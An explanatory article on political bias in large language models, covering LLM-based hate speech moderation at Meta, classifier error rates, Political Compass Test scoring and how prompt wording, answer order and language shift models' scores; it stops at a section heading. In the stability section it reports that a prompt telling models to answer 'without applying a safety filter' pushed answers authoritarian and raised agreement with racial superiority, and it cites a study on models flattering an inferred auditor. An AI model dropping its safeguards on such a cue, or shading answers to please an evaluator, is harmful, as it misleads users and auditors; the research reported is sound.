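# Political bias in large language models and its effect on hate speech detection

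## What it means for a hate speech detector to be politically biased

A hate speech detector is a program that decides whether a post attacks people for a characteristic such as their race or religion. Social media companies have run such programs alongside human moderators for years, and increasingly build them on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. Many of these models give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. This has raised the concern that a detector built on such a model will be harder on right-wing speech than on left-wing speech, or slower to protect right-wing groups. Whether that happens depends partly on what one means by bias and partly on what counts as hate speech.

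Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the best-documented case of the move to LLMs. In May 2025, a report carried by the US public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted the company's claim that LLMs were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside firms for human reviewers. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement does not call the new systems LLMs, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described them as built on LLMs. Citing the Financial Times, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) later reported that LLMs had already replaced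 half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company expected AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of 2026.

None of these figures is specific to hate speech. The successes Meta listed in March concerned scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation. Less is public about other companies, but the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wrote in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that Meta "and other technology companies" are moving toward LLMs for moderation.

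The politics of the change is already in dispute. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the AI systems often miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless" and said that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10 percent more violations. Those figures are averages over all posts, and an average can stay the same or improve even when the mistakes affect some people much more than others.

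### From a post to a decision

Developers turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning or prompting it. In fine-tuning, they take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on posts that people have labelled as hateful or not, adjusting its weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In prompting, they leave the weights unchanged and write an instruction, for example a definition of hate speech followed by the post and a request to answer yes or no. They then treat the model's answer as the classification.

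Bias can enter the two methods in different ways. A fine-tuned classifier learns much of its standard from the labellers, so if they were stricter with one political side, it will tend to be too. A prompted classifier relies on the written definition and on whatever the model absorbed about hate and politics in its general training. In practice the two methods mix. For example, according to heise, the training material for Meta's moderation LLMs included earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals.

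Knowing which kind of system a platform uses does not reveal how strict it is. In a study described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes ran 1.3 million synthetic sentences through seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems often disagreed about identical sentences. Mistral's dedicated service was the most likely to classify material as hate speech, while GPT-4o was among the most measured.

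Many classifiers produce a score before they assign a label. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including hate and harassment, along with a true-or-false flag. With a prompted model, an operator can get a similar score by asking for a rating or by reading the probability the model assigns to the answer "yes".

The threshold is the score a post must reach before the classifier flags it. If the operator sets it at 0.5, a post with a score of 0.6 is flagged; at 0.8, the same post passes. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the scores separate hateful from harmless posts perfectly, any threshold will miss some hateful posts, flag some harmless ones, or both. The same threshold may also flag different posts after the model changes. OpenAI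 plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

A detector can be politically slanted even if no one gives it a political rule. Suppose a model assigns slightly higher scores to posts in the style of one side than to equally hateful posts in the style of the other. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the detector will flag posts in the first style at a lower level of hatefulness.

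### Whom the definitions protect

Most definitions of hate speech describe it as an attack on people based on a characteristic from a protected list. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions". Its list includes race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease, with partial protection for age and for refugees and migrants. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* has a somewhat different list, which adds veteran status and the victims of major violent events, but neither list includes political affiliation.

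European Union law is narrower. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Its preamble mentions "political convictions" only as a criterion that states may add to the separate offences of condoning or denying genocide and similar crimes.

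Some laws do mention politics, though the clearest examples are hate crime laws, which punish an act such as an assault more heavily because of its motive. Washington, D.C. includes political affiliation in its definition of a bias-related crime (D.C. Council, *§ 22–3701. Definitions*). A 2022 guide to hate crime laws from the OSCE, a European security organisation, quotes Czech, Polish and Andorran provisions that mention political opinion or affiliation.

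The sentences "conservatives are vermin" and "liberals are vermin" are usually classed as abuse, not hate speech. OpenAI, for example, puts hateful content about "non-protected groups (e.g., chess players)" under harassment. A classifier that leaves an ugly sentence about conservatives out of its hate category may therefore be applying its definition correctly. If a researcher's test data label that sentence as hate, the study will count it as a missed case even though it isn't one under the platform's own rule. But a classifier that flags only one of the two sentences is treating the groups unequally, whether or not its definition counts either sentence as hate.

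The boundary is also less clear than the lists suggest. Meta sometimes treats certain words as proxies for a protected characteristic, so the policy could cover a political label that stands in for a religion or an ethnic group in some country. Much political argument is also about protected groups. The same policy leaves room for criticism of immigration policy, and for insulting language or calls for exclusion in discussions of transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality. Left and right disagree about these subjects, so making the rule stricter or looser changes how many posts from each side break it, even if a detector applies it without mistakes. That would be a political effect of the rule, not a bias of the detector. Human labellers also often disagree about which posts break the rule, which makes a detector's mistakes harder to count.

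### Author side and target side

A hate speech detector can be biased by the politics of a post's author, or by the politics or identity of its target, the group the post is about. A right-wing author may attack Muslims, liberals or other conservatives, so a detector can treat authors equally across the political spectrum and still be biased about targets.

The two kinds of bias can also produce each other. A detector usually receives only the text of a post, not information about its author. Suppose it catches nearly all hate against immigrants but misses much of the hate against Christians, and that hateful posts by right-wing authors are more often about immigrants while those by left-wing authors are more often about Christians. The detector will then miss more hate from left-wing authors. Researchers who sorted the posts only by author would find this gap but could easily mistake its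 cause.

Wrongly flagging harmless posts harms the people who wrote them, while missing hate speech harms members of the group it attacks. The complaint that moderation "silences conservatives" concerns the treatment of authors, whereas the complaint that it tolerates abuse of Christians concerns the protection of targets, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

### Why accuracy can hide the difference

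Researchers mostly measure such gaps with two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags as hateful. The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses; recall is one minus this rate. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it counts both kinds of error together.

Suppose a classifier labels two sets of 1,000 posts, one by right-wing authors and one by left-wing authors. Each set contains 200 hateful posts and 800 non-hateful ones.

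| | Right-wing authors | Left-wing authors |
|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful posts wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Hateful posts missed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Posts flagged in all | 240 (24%) | 160 (16%) |

The classifier makes 120 mistakes on each set, so its accuracy is 88% on both, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal a bias. But it flags harmless posts by right-wing authors twice as often as harmless posts by left-wing authors, and it misses hateful posts by left-wing authors twice as often as hateful posts by right-wing authors. Both differences make it stricter with the right. One would expect this pattern if right-wing posts received somewhat higher scores and the same threshold applied to both groups.

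Something similar happens with real models. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gianluca Demartini and colleagues told six LLMs to judge hateful text and memes while playing characters with different politics. Changing the character shifted recall and precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) but did not significantly change overall accuracy. A company's system could therefore make fewer mistakes than humans on average and still show this pattern. Ruling that out would require the two error rates separately for each political side. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results.

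Gaps between the two groups can have different causes. If the classifier had wrongly flagged more harmless posts by right-wing authors and also missed more of their hateful ones, it would be worse at reading right-wing posts, perhaps because of unfamiliar slang or irony, rather than stricter with them. A difference in the detection rate, the share of all posts flagged, is even weaker evidence of bias because it also depends on how many posts are hateful. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts and missed 40% of hateful ones in both groups, but 300 of the 1,000 right-wing posts were hateful and only 200 of the 1,000 left-wing ones. It would flag 215 right-wing posts and 160 left-wing ones.

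Sample size matters as well, particularly for missed hate. With 200 hateful posts on each side, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap between miss rates of 20% and 40%. With 20 on each side, the same rates would mean four missed posts and eight, and chance could easily produce that difference. Hateful posts are a small minority of most collections, so a study with thousands of posts can end up calculating its false negative rates from a few dozen.

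### Three claims to keep apart

People who call a hate speech detector politically biased are usually making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model has a political leaning, that its errors are uneven, and that the leaning causes the unevenness.

A model's political leaning is the position its answers or texts take on political questions, as determined by a stated measure such as the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Researchers can identify a leaning without using hateful posts. To show that a model's errors are uneven, they need posts with trustworthy labels and must know the political side of each post's author or target, but they do not need to ask the model about politics.

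Political leaning and uneven errors in hate speech detection don't imply each other. A model might favour higher taxes on every questionnaire and still apply a definition of hate speech evenly, since the definition has nothing to do with taxes. Uneven errors can come from labellers, the slang and topics that each side uses, or a training set with many examples of hate against some groups and few against others.

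The causal claim is the hardest to establish. It is that changing the model's leaning, and nothing else, would also change the gap in its errors. Finding a left-leaning model that is stricter with right-wing authors does not establish this, because a third factor may cause both the leaning and the strictness, or the two may be unrelated. Suppose a company fine-tunes a left-leaning model on past decisions by human reviewers who were stricter with right-wing posts. The resulting detector could show the pattern in the table above, but so could a model with no measurable leaning trained on the same decisions.

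## Questionnaires that place a model on the political map

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. Researchers give a model the questionnaire's statements one at a time, then score its answers as they would a person's to find its political position. They often use the Political Compass Test (PCT), which has been online since 2001. Some instead use voting advice tools, which compare a user's answers with those of political parties.

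### How the Political Compass Test keeps score

The PCT's 62 statements range from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so they must take a side on every statement. The website then returns two coordinates, each between -10 and +10. The economic axis runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). Researchers call the quadrant where both coordinates are negative the "libertarian left".

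*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example the statement that, if economic globalisation is inevitable, it should "primarily serve humanity rather than the interests ...". Agreeing moves a respondent to the left, but the website does not disclose by how much.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, inferred the website's scoring rule from its outputs. They submitted 372 randomly generated sets of answers and recorded the coordinates it returned for each. They then fitted a linear formula to 322 of the results and used it to predict the other 50. The predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points.

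The rule is a weighted sum. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the website adds up the points for all the statements that belong to an axis:

coordinate = constant + points for answer 1 + points for answer 2 + …

Eighteen statements affect only the economic coordinate, and 43 affect only the social one. One other statement, about whether a free market needs limits on multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither.

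Changing the answer to one economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average. For a social statement, the social coordinate moves by 0.47 points. At these averages, 18 economic statements or 43 social statements cover about 20 points, the full length of an axis. If the globalisation statement has the average weight, a model that switches from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves about 1.1 points to the left.

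Fewer answers determine the economic coordinate, so chance affects it more. The variances that Debevc and colleagues calculated imply that random answers produce a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A model's economic score of -1.5 on a single test is therefore compatible with random answers.

Some of the social statements are closely related to hate speech. One asserts racial superiority, and rejecting it counts as libertarian. Training a model not to endorse racism therefore moves its score toward the libertarian end, whatever its answers on other subjects. The effect of a single statement is small, because no social statement is worth more than 0.57 points. Still, part of a libertarian score may come from training that any developer of a hate speech detector would want.

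### Getting an answer from a model

A person taking the test clicks a button, but a model produces text, which may be a refusal or a paragraph of qualifications. Researchers have found several ways to handle this problem.

The simplest way to get a model to answer a questionnaire is forced choice, in which the prompt lists the options and tells the model to reply with one of them. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) also inserted the words "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's message, so that the model would continue the sentence as if it were its own. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used forced choice for an experiment with millions of responses because open-ended answers would have taken too much computing. However, forced choice records an opinion even when the model would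 normally decline to give one.

Another approach is to read the probabilities of the possible answers. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Debevc and colleagues labelled the four answers with letters or numbers, ended the prompt where the label should come, and read the probability the model gave each label. They then rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate an average score.

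Suppose the four answers to a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are worth +0.6, +0.2, -0.2 and -0.6 points, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. The average weighted by these probabilities is -0.12 points, whereas the most probable answer alone would give -0.2. The average reflects the model's uncertainty without the researcher having to ask the same question many times. However, the method requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

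Researchers can also let the model answer in its own words and then map the text to one of the options. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the mapping can introduce errors. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 do the mapping and compared it with his own reading of 119 answers from chat models, finding 93% agreement. In an additional experiment, Debevc and colleagues had each model classify its own reply. Where both the reply and the classification were clear, they matched in 95% of cases overall, but in only 75% for the smallest model.

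Indirect questions can also reduce refusals, according to *POW* (2025), which used them to give 27 models the PCT. Both the choice of method and the wording of the prompt can change a model's coordinates.

### From 24 chat models to the models of 2026

Early results were more varied than later ones. In 2023, Feng and colleagues placed 14 models, several of them predating ChatGPT, on the PCT and found that some were relatively conservative. In December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado ran a study that focused on models built for conversation. He gave 24 of them, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, 11 political tests ten times each.

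On the PCT, the 24 models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put most models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrist. Because so many tests agree, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk in the PCT's scoring, but the Nolan Test shows that the same model can be classified as left-leaning on one test and centrist on another.

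Refusals make some of these scores harder to interpret. On average, 11% of replies contained no usable answer. For GPT-4 it was 33%, mostly because it often declined to express political preferences. Rozado repeated a question up to ten times until he got an answer. GPT-4's coordinates therefore describe what it answers when someone keeps asking, which may differ from what a user sees the first time.

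He also tested five base models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained for conversation. They landed closer to the centre. However, 42% of their replies were unusable, and GPT-3.5's mapping of their answers agreed with his own only 56% of the time. He called these results inconclusive, so they are weak evidence that the lean comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

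Newer models give similar results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on the PCT, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and all six leaned left. It scored them on a scale from -2 to +2 instead of using the test's own coordinates, so the numbers cannot be compared with Rozado's. Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the centre at -0.42, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were furthest left at -1.23. All six also scored on the left in a separate 25-item questionnaire from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

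A larger comparison by Sakhawat and colleagues covered 26 models and three questionnaires. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.3% of the resulting placements were in the libertarian left. The direction of the result is therefore one of the more consistent findings in this research. How far left a model is, and compared with whom, is much less settled.

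### Agreement with German parties

The PCT's statements are general, and some are dated. The Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool, uses current ones. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new version before every major election, and the parties supply their official answers. In 2024, one of the 38 statements was that the EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes. Users can agree, disagree or remain neutral.

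The tool then calculates a percentage of agreement with each party by averaging scores over all statements. Two identical answers count as 1, a neutral answer paired with a yes or no counts as 0.5, and opposite answers count as 0. A model that always answers "neutral" would therefore agree 50% with every party that answered yes or no to every statement.

Rettenberger and colleagues tested five open models, which anyone can download, on the version for the 2024 European election in German and English. Llama 3 70B's answers showed the clearest positions. (70B means 70 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.) In German, its answers agreed 88.2% with the Greens, 78.9% with the Left Party and 21.1% with the far-right AfD. The smaller models had less extreme scores. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so consistently that the researchers could not match it with any party.

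Models again agreed more with left-wing than right-wing parties when tested on the 2025 German federal election. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), three models agreed on average 79.3% with the Greens and about 76% with both the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Left Party. None agreed more than about 32% with the AfD.

These percentages are easier to interpret than PCT coordinates because they refer to parties that people vote for. But every statement counts equally unless the user marks some as more important, and a party's score depends on which issues the editors chose. Agreement of 79% with the Greens also does not show that a model supports the Greens, because the same model can agree almost as much with two other parties.

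### Do larger models lean further left?

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, turned agreement scores into a single left-right number. They tested seven open models on the 38 statements for the 2025 election and built an imaginary parliament for each model, giving parties seats in proportion to the model's agreement with them. They assigned each party a value based on where it sits in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament: -1 for the Left Party, -0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the centre-right CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. A model's score is the average value of all the seats in its parliament.

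Suppose a model agrees 80% with the Left Party, 75% with the SPD, 80% with the Greens, 50% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD. Its score is (-80 - 37.5 + 0 + 25 + 25) / 310, or about 22% to the left. The largest models in the study also averaged about 22%, while those with 32 billion parameters averaged 14% and those with 7 or 8 billion averaged 9%.

Seven models is a small sample, and they differ in more than size. The 14-language study by Gurgurov and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compares different sizes within three model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse). The researchers used the PCT's own translations and 11 versions of the surrounding prompt. In all three families, the larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers. Aya Expanse 8B's results fell in several quarters of the map depending on the language, while nearly all of the 32B version's results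 clustered in the libertarian left.

The pattern did not hold in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish or Persian, where answers either shifted little or moved toward the centre or the authoritarian right. English answers, by contrast, were among the most left-leaning and libertarian, particularly in the larger models. Testing these models only in English would therefore tend to overstate how far left they lean in other languages.

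Part of the size effect may reflect how well models understand the statements rather than their politics. A model that barely understands them will answer inconsistently, and its errors will tend to cancel out and leave its score near zero. Debevc and colleagues checked for this by measuring the share of each model's answers that pointed toward the libertarian left, which would be about 50% by chance. On economic statements, the share rose with size from exactly 50% for Gemma 3 1B to 71% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen 3 family.

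Neutral answers have a similar effect in the Wahl-O-Mat, where they pull a model's agreement with most parties toward 50% and so move its left-right score toward zero. Rettenberger and colleagues found that small models often stayed neutral, especially in English, while Llama 3 70B never did. At least some of the difference between small and large models therefore comes from how readily and consistently they answer.

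Size may also matter less across models from different developers than within one model family. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that Peng and colleagues compared 43 models in 2026 and found that size did not predict a model's political position. This may still be consistent with the results above, because differences in how developers train their models could hide an effect of size. But the finding means that one cannot infer a model's leaning from its number of parameters.

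### What zero means

Zero on the PCT is the midpoint of the test's own scale, not the measured average of an electorate, so a score of -3.69 does not show that a model is left of the average person. The Political Compass website explains the economic axis with historical figures. It places Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot on the hard left, Gandhi less far to the left, Margaret Thatcher well to the right and General Pinochet further right still.

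A model at -3.69 on the economic axis would be close to the average voter in a country where that average was -3, but almost six points away in a country where it was +2. The test's zero can also stay fixed while a society's average position moves. Debevc and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, the statements and their weights have hardly changed since 2001, although some issues that once divided left and right no longer do.

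Zero also has a peculiar meaning in Exler and colleagues' score. They assigned it to the Greens, a party they describe as centre-left, because the Greens occupy the third of five places in the Bundestag's seating order. They put the real parliament 37% to the right of zero, but the seats the parties won in 2025 (64 for the Left Party, 120 for the SPD, 85 for the Greens, 208 for the CDU/CSU and 152 for the AfD) give about 21% under their formula. Even the correct figure is not directly comparable with a model's score, because a voter chooses one party whereas a model's agreement is spread over all five, which keeps its score closer to zero.

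One way to get a more meaningful zero is to have politicians answer the same questions. Barmettler did this with Smartvote, the Swiss counterpart of the Wahl-O-Mat. Before the 2023 election, 184 members of the National Council from the six main parties had completed the Smartvote questionnaire. Using 67 of its questions, he calculated the dimensions along which the members' answers differed most. The first dimension closely followed the parties' usual left-right order. He then placed 66 models on the same map, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected the models' last answers in March 2026.

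All 66 models were to the left of the members' average, but as a group they were closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party, both in the middle of the Swiss party system. Both results are possible because the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, supplied 58 of the 184 members and pulled the average to the right. Someone could therefore use the same answers to call the models left-wing, by citing the average, or moderate, by citing the nearest parties.

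## How stable the questionnaire scores are

Many of these scores are based on one instruction, one order for the answers and usually one language. If another reasonable choice would have given the same model a different score, the score partly reflects the prompt. Several teams have therefore varied the prompt while leaving the model unchanged.

### Without the forced choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the PCT. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice. They then showed the statements and the four possible answers to ten models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, without telling them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a usable answer to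 76% of the statements.

The researchers also read 100 of the unusable replies. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Outright refusals were rare, so a forced choice mostly replaces balanced or evasive replies.

How researchers force a choice also affects whether models give usable answers. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made one version of GPT-3.5 more compliant, but the Llama 2 models stopped giving usable answers. The two GPT-4 models gave few or no usable answers, however insistent the prompt was.

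### Small changes in wording

For the two models that complied most often, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement, keeping its meaning and the statements the same. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, rather than for its "perspective", moved it from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5). Switching between two other wordings moved GPT-3.5 from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4). Each move is about three points on the map, more than the distance between the positions that the PCT website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

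A few changed answers can move a model this far along the economic axis, because switching just two from one extreme to the other shifts the score by more than two points. But GPT-3.5 reversed its answers to 23 of the 62 statements, agreeing under one wording and disagreeing under another, and Mistral reversed its answers to 14. Both models still stayed in the libertarian left under all ten wordings.

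Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero (2024), in *The Elusiveness of Detecting Political Bias in Language Models*, tested positive and negative paraphrases of the Political Compass Test's questions. They concluded that subtle changes in phrasing and context easily influence a model's apparent orientation.

Röttger and colleagues always used the model's most probable answer, which probably made the contradictions more frequent. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, it will answer "agree" every time the question is repeated, so it looks stable. But a rewording that shifts each probability by two points will reverse the answer. Debevc and colleagues found that, in their larger models, forcing sharper choices made the answers less random but more sensitive to the prompt. A study that repeats one prompt and gets the same score each time has therefore not shown that the score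 is robust.

Finally, Röttger and colleagues had the two models write short texts, such as a blog post, that took a clear side on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own texts. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

The researchers describe this as a shift toward right-leaning and libertarian answers, but the evidence for the rightward shift is thin. Their percentages correspond to four of six economic statements for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral, which chance could easily produce. The libertarian shift is clearer, at 11 of 13 social statements for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. However, agreeing is the authoritarian answer to most of the PCT's social statements, so a model that simply agrees less often will look more libertarian.

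### Neutral training also moves the score

If the PCT measured something like a political conviction, training a model on mathematics should not change its score. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested this by fine-tuning four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of eight datasets. Four datasets were politically neutral: film reviews, general conversations, mathematical problems and summaries of scientific papers. The other four contained political material, such as news articles and conversations with US voters.

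They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the PCT, using Röttger and colleagues' ten wordings and several settings for how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. This produced 2,693 completed tests. The settings usually made little difference, but the wording significantly changed the economic score of all four original models.

Fine-tuning also changed the scores, and neutral text did so about as often as political text. Four models and four pairs of datasets gave 16 comparisons for each kind of text. Neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 comparisons and political text in 13, and each significantly changed the economic score in 11. Some of the neutral effects were large. Training Llama 3 8B on mathematics moved its economic score by 3.2 points, whereas training it on political questions and answers moved it by only 0.4. In other cases political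 text had the larger effect. For example, Gemma 3 4B's economic score moved by 1.5 points after training on news articles but hardly changed after training on film reviews.

These counts show that a changed score after training is weak evidence of a changed political leaning, possibly because training alters how a small model handles the four-answer format. Researchers who train a model on partisan text therefore need a comparison model trained on neutral text. The counts do not rule out an effect specific to political text, because they leave out the size and direction of the changes.

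### Averaging over 300 versions of the test

Debevc and colleagues measured the variation and averaged it out. They tested eight models: Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They varied the language, the instruction, any introductory text, the labels of the answers (such as A to D or 1 to 4), the order of the answers, and whether the question or the answers came first. With 14 languages, these choices allow 13,440 different prompts per statement.

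Running all of them would have taken too much computation, so the researchers sampled 300 combinations in which every setting of a factor appeared about equally often (each language, for example, appeared about 21 times). They ran each combination on all 62 statements at three levels of precision, with the model's weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Lower precision saves memory but could change a model's answers.

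The order of the answers needs special care because language models can favour a position in a list or a particular label, whatever the text says. Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements to cancel these habits:

| Arrangement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A: strongly disagree | B: disagree | C: agree | D: strongly agree |
| Answers reversed | A: strongly agree | B: agree | C: disagree | D: strongly disagree |
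| Labels reversed | D: strongly disagree | C: disagree | B: agree | A: strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D: strongly agree | C: agree | B: disagree | A: strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first answer, or always picks the label A, will strongly disagree in two of the four arrangements and strongly agree in the other two. Its average score is therefore (0, 0), the same as for random guessing.

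The researchers calculate that, with only one arrangement, a model that always picks the first answer scores about (0, +4.36). The economic score is zero because agreeing counts as left-wing on nine of the 18 economic statements and as right-wing on the other nine. On the social statements, agreeing moves the score one way on 31 and the other way on 12. An extreme answer is worth about 0.235 points, so the surplus of 19 statements adds up to roughly 4.5 points.

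Debevc and colleagues call this artefact authoritarian, but they list "strongly disagree" first, and always disagreeing should give a libertarian score of about the same size. In either direction, the artefact is as large as the average social score of -4.19 that Rozado reported for 24 chat models. A fixed preference for one position could therefore create or hide a score of that size, though this does not mean that Rozado's result is an artefact.

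Newer models may have less of this problem. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies, reversed the order of its answer options and found an average change of only 0.03 on its agreement scale. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average across models.

Reordering also does not remove a model's tendency to agree. A model that agrees with every statement, wherever the word "agree" appears, will still move along the social axis. This effect can be large. One introductory text told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out a reply before choosing, this text moved the social score toward the authoritarian end by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. In an exploratory comparison, agreement with the statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step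 scale.

Language, instructions and the order of the answers had statistically significant effects on the seven models above 1 billion parameters. Precision mattered least. The 300 combinations leave out other possible influences, such as the user's identity and the model's version, which *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists in its review of earlier work.

### The language of the test

Language was one of the largest influences on Debevc and colleagues' scores, often moving them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a score about as much as French or German, so the researchers found no simple divide between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. They think a model more likely has one underlying pattern, shifted by translation and language-specific habits, than a separate political outlook for each language.

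The 0.5 to 0.8 points describe the typical spread over many languages, but the difference between two particular languages can be much larger. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT. GPT-3.5 scored (-5.7, -3.9) in English but (-0.9, 0.3) in French. GPT-5.2 moved the other way on the economic axis, from -5.7 to -7.4, while Qwen 2.5 barely moved.

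Adding a fixed amount to every French score would not correct for this, because the models' scores move in different directions. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models also changed order when the test switched from English to Spanish or French, though some of those models were already almost tied. The general direction was far more stable. All 15 combinations of model and language were economically left of zero, and 14 were also libertarian.

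A poor translation could produce such differences without any change in the model. To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the English statements by machine. Thirteen language differences had been robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few particular statements. With the new translations, 12 of them kept their direction and remained robust, so the official translations cannot explain the overall pattern.

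Other tests give smaller differences. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber and colleagues found almost no difference across five Western European languages using 239 statements from voting advice tools. That result covers only the six of 15 screened models that passed a robustness check, so it may not apply to less consistent models.

Averages are again more stable than single scores. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the pattern of average scores by language and topic reproduced with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the individual scores behind those averages.

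### Why a score near zero may mean nothing

Gemma 3 1B landed near the centre of the map in Debevc and colleagues' test because its strong answers cancelled each other out. Its most probable answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for almost 80% of the statements, but only 50% of its answers pointed toward the libertarian left, which is what chance would produce.

The researchers define directional agreement as the share of answers that point toward the libertarian left. It also rises with model size on social statements, reaching 70% in the largest Gemma model and 69% in the largest Qwen model. On economic statements, Gemma 3 27B scored 71%, which means about 13 of its 18 answers pointed left and five pointed right.

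A moderate model would answer differently from Gemma 3 1B. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose extreme answers on only 21% of economic statements, down from 61%, while its directional agreement fell much less, from 71% to 64%. Its answers still leaned left, but more mildly, whereas the small model's pattern was random. Both patterns bring a score closer to zero, so someone looking only at coordinates could confuse them.

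The finding also makes Kamal and colleagues' results easier to interpret. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which reached only 56% directional agreement on economic statements in Debevc and colleagues' test. This is close to chance, so the model had little political consistency for training to preserve.

### Letting the model reason first

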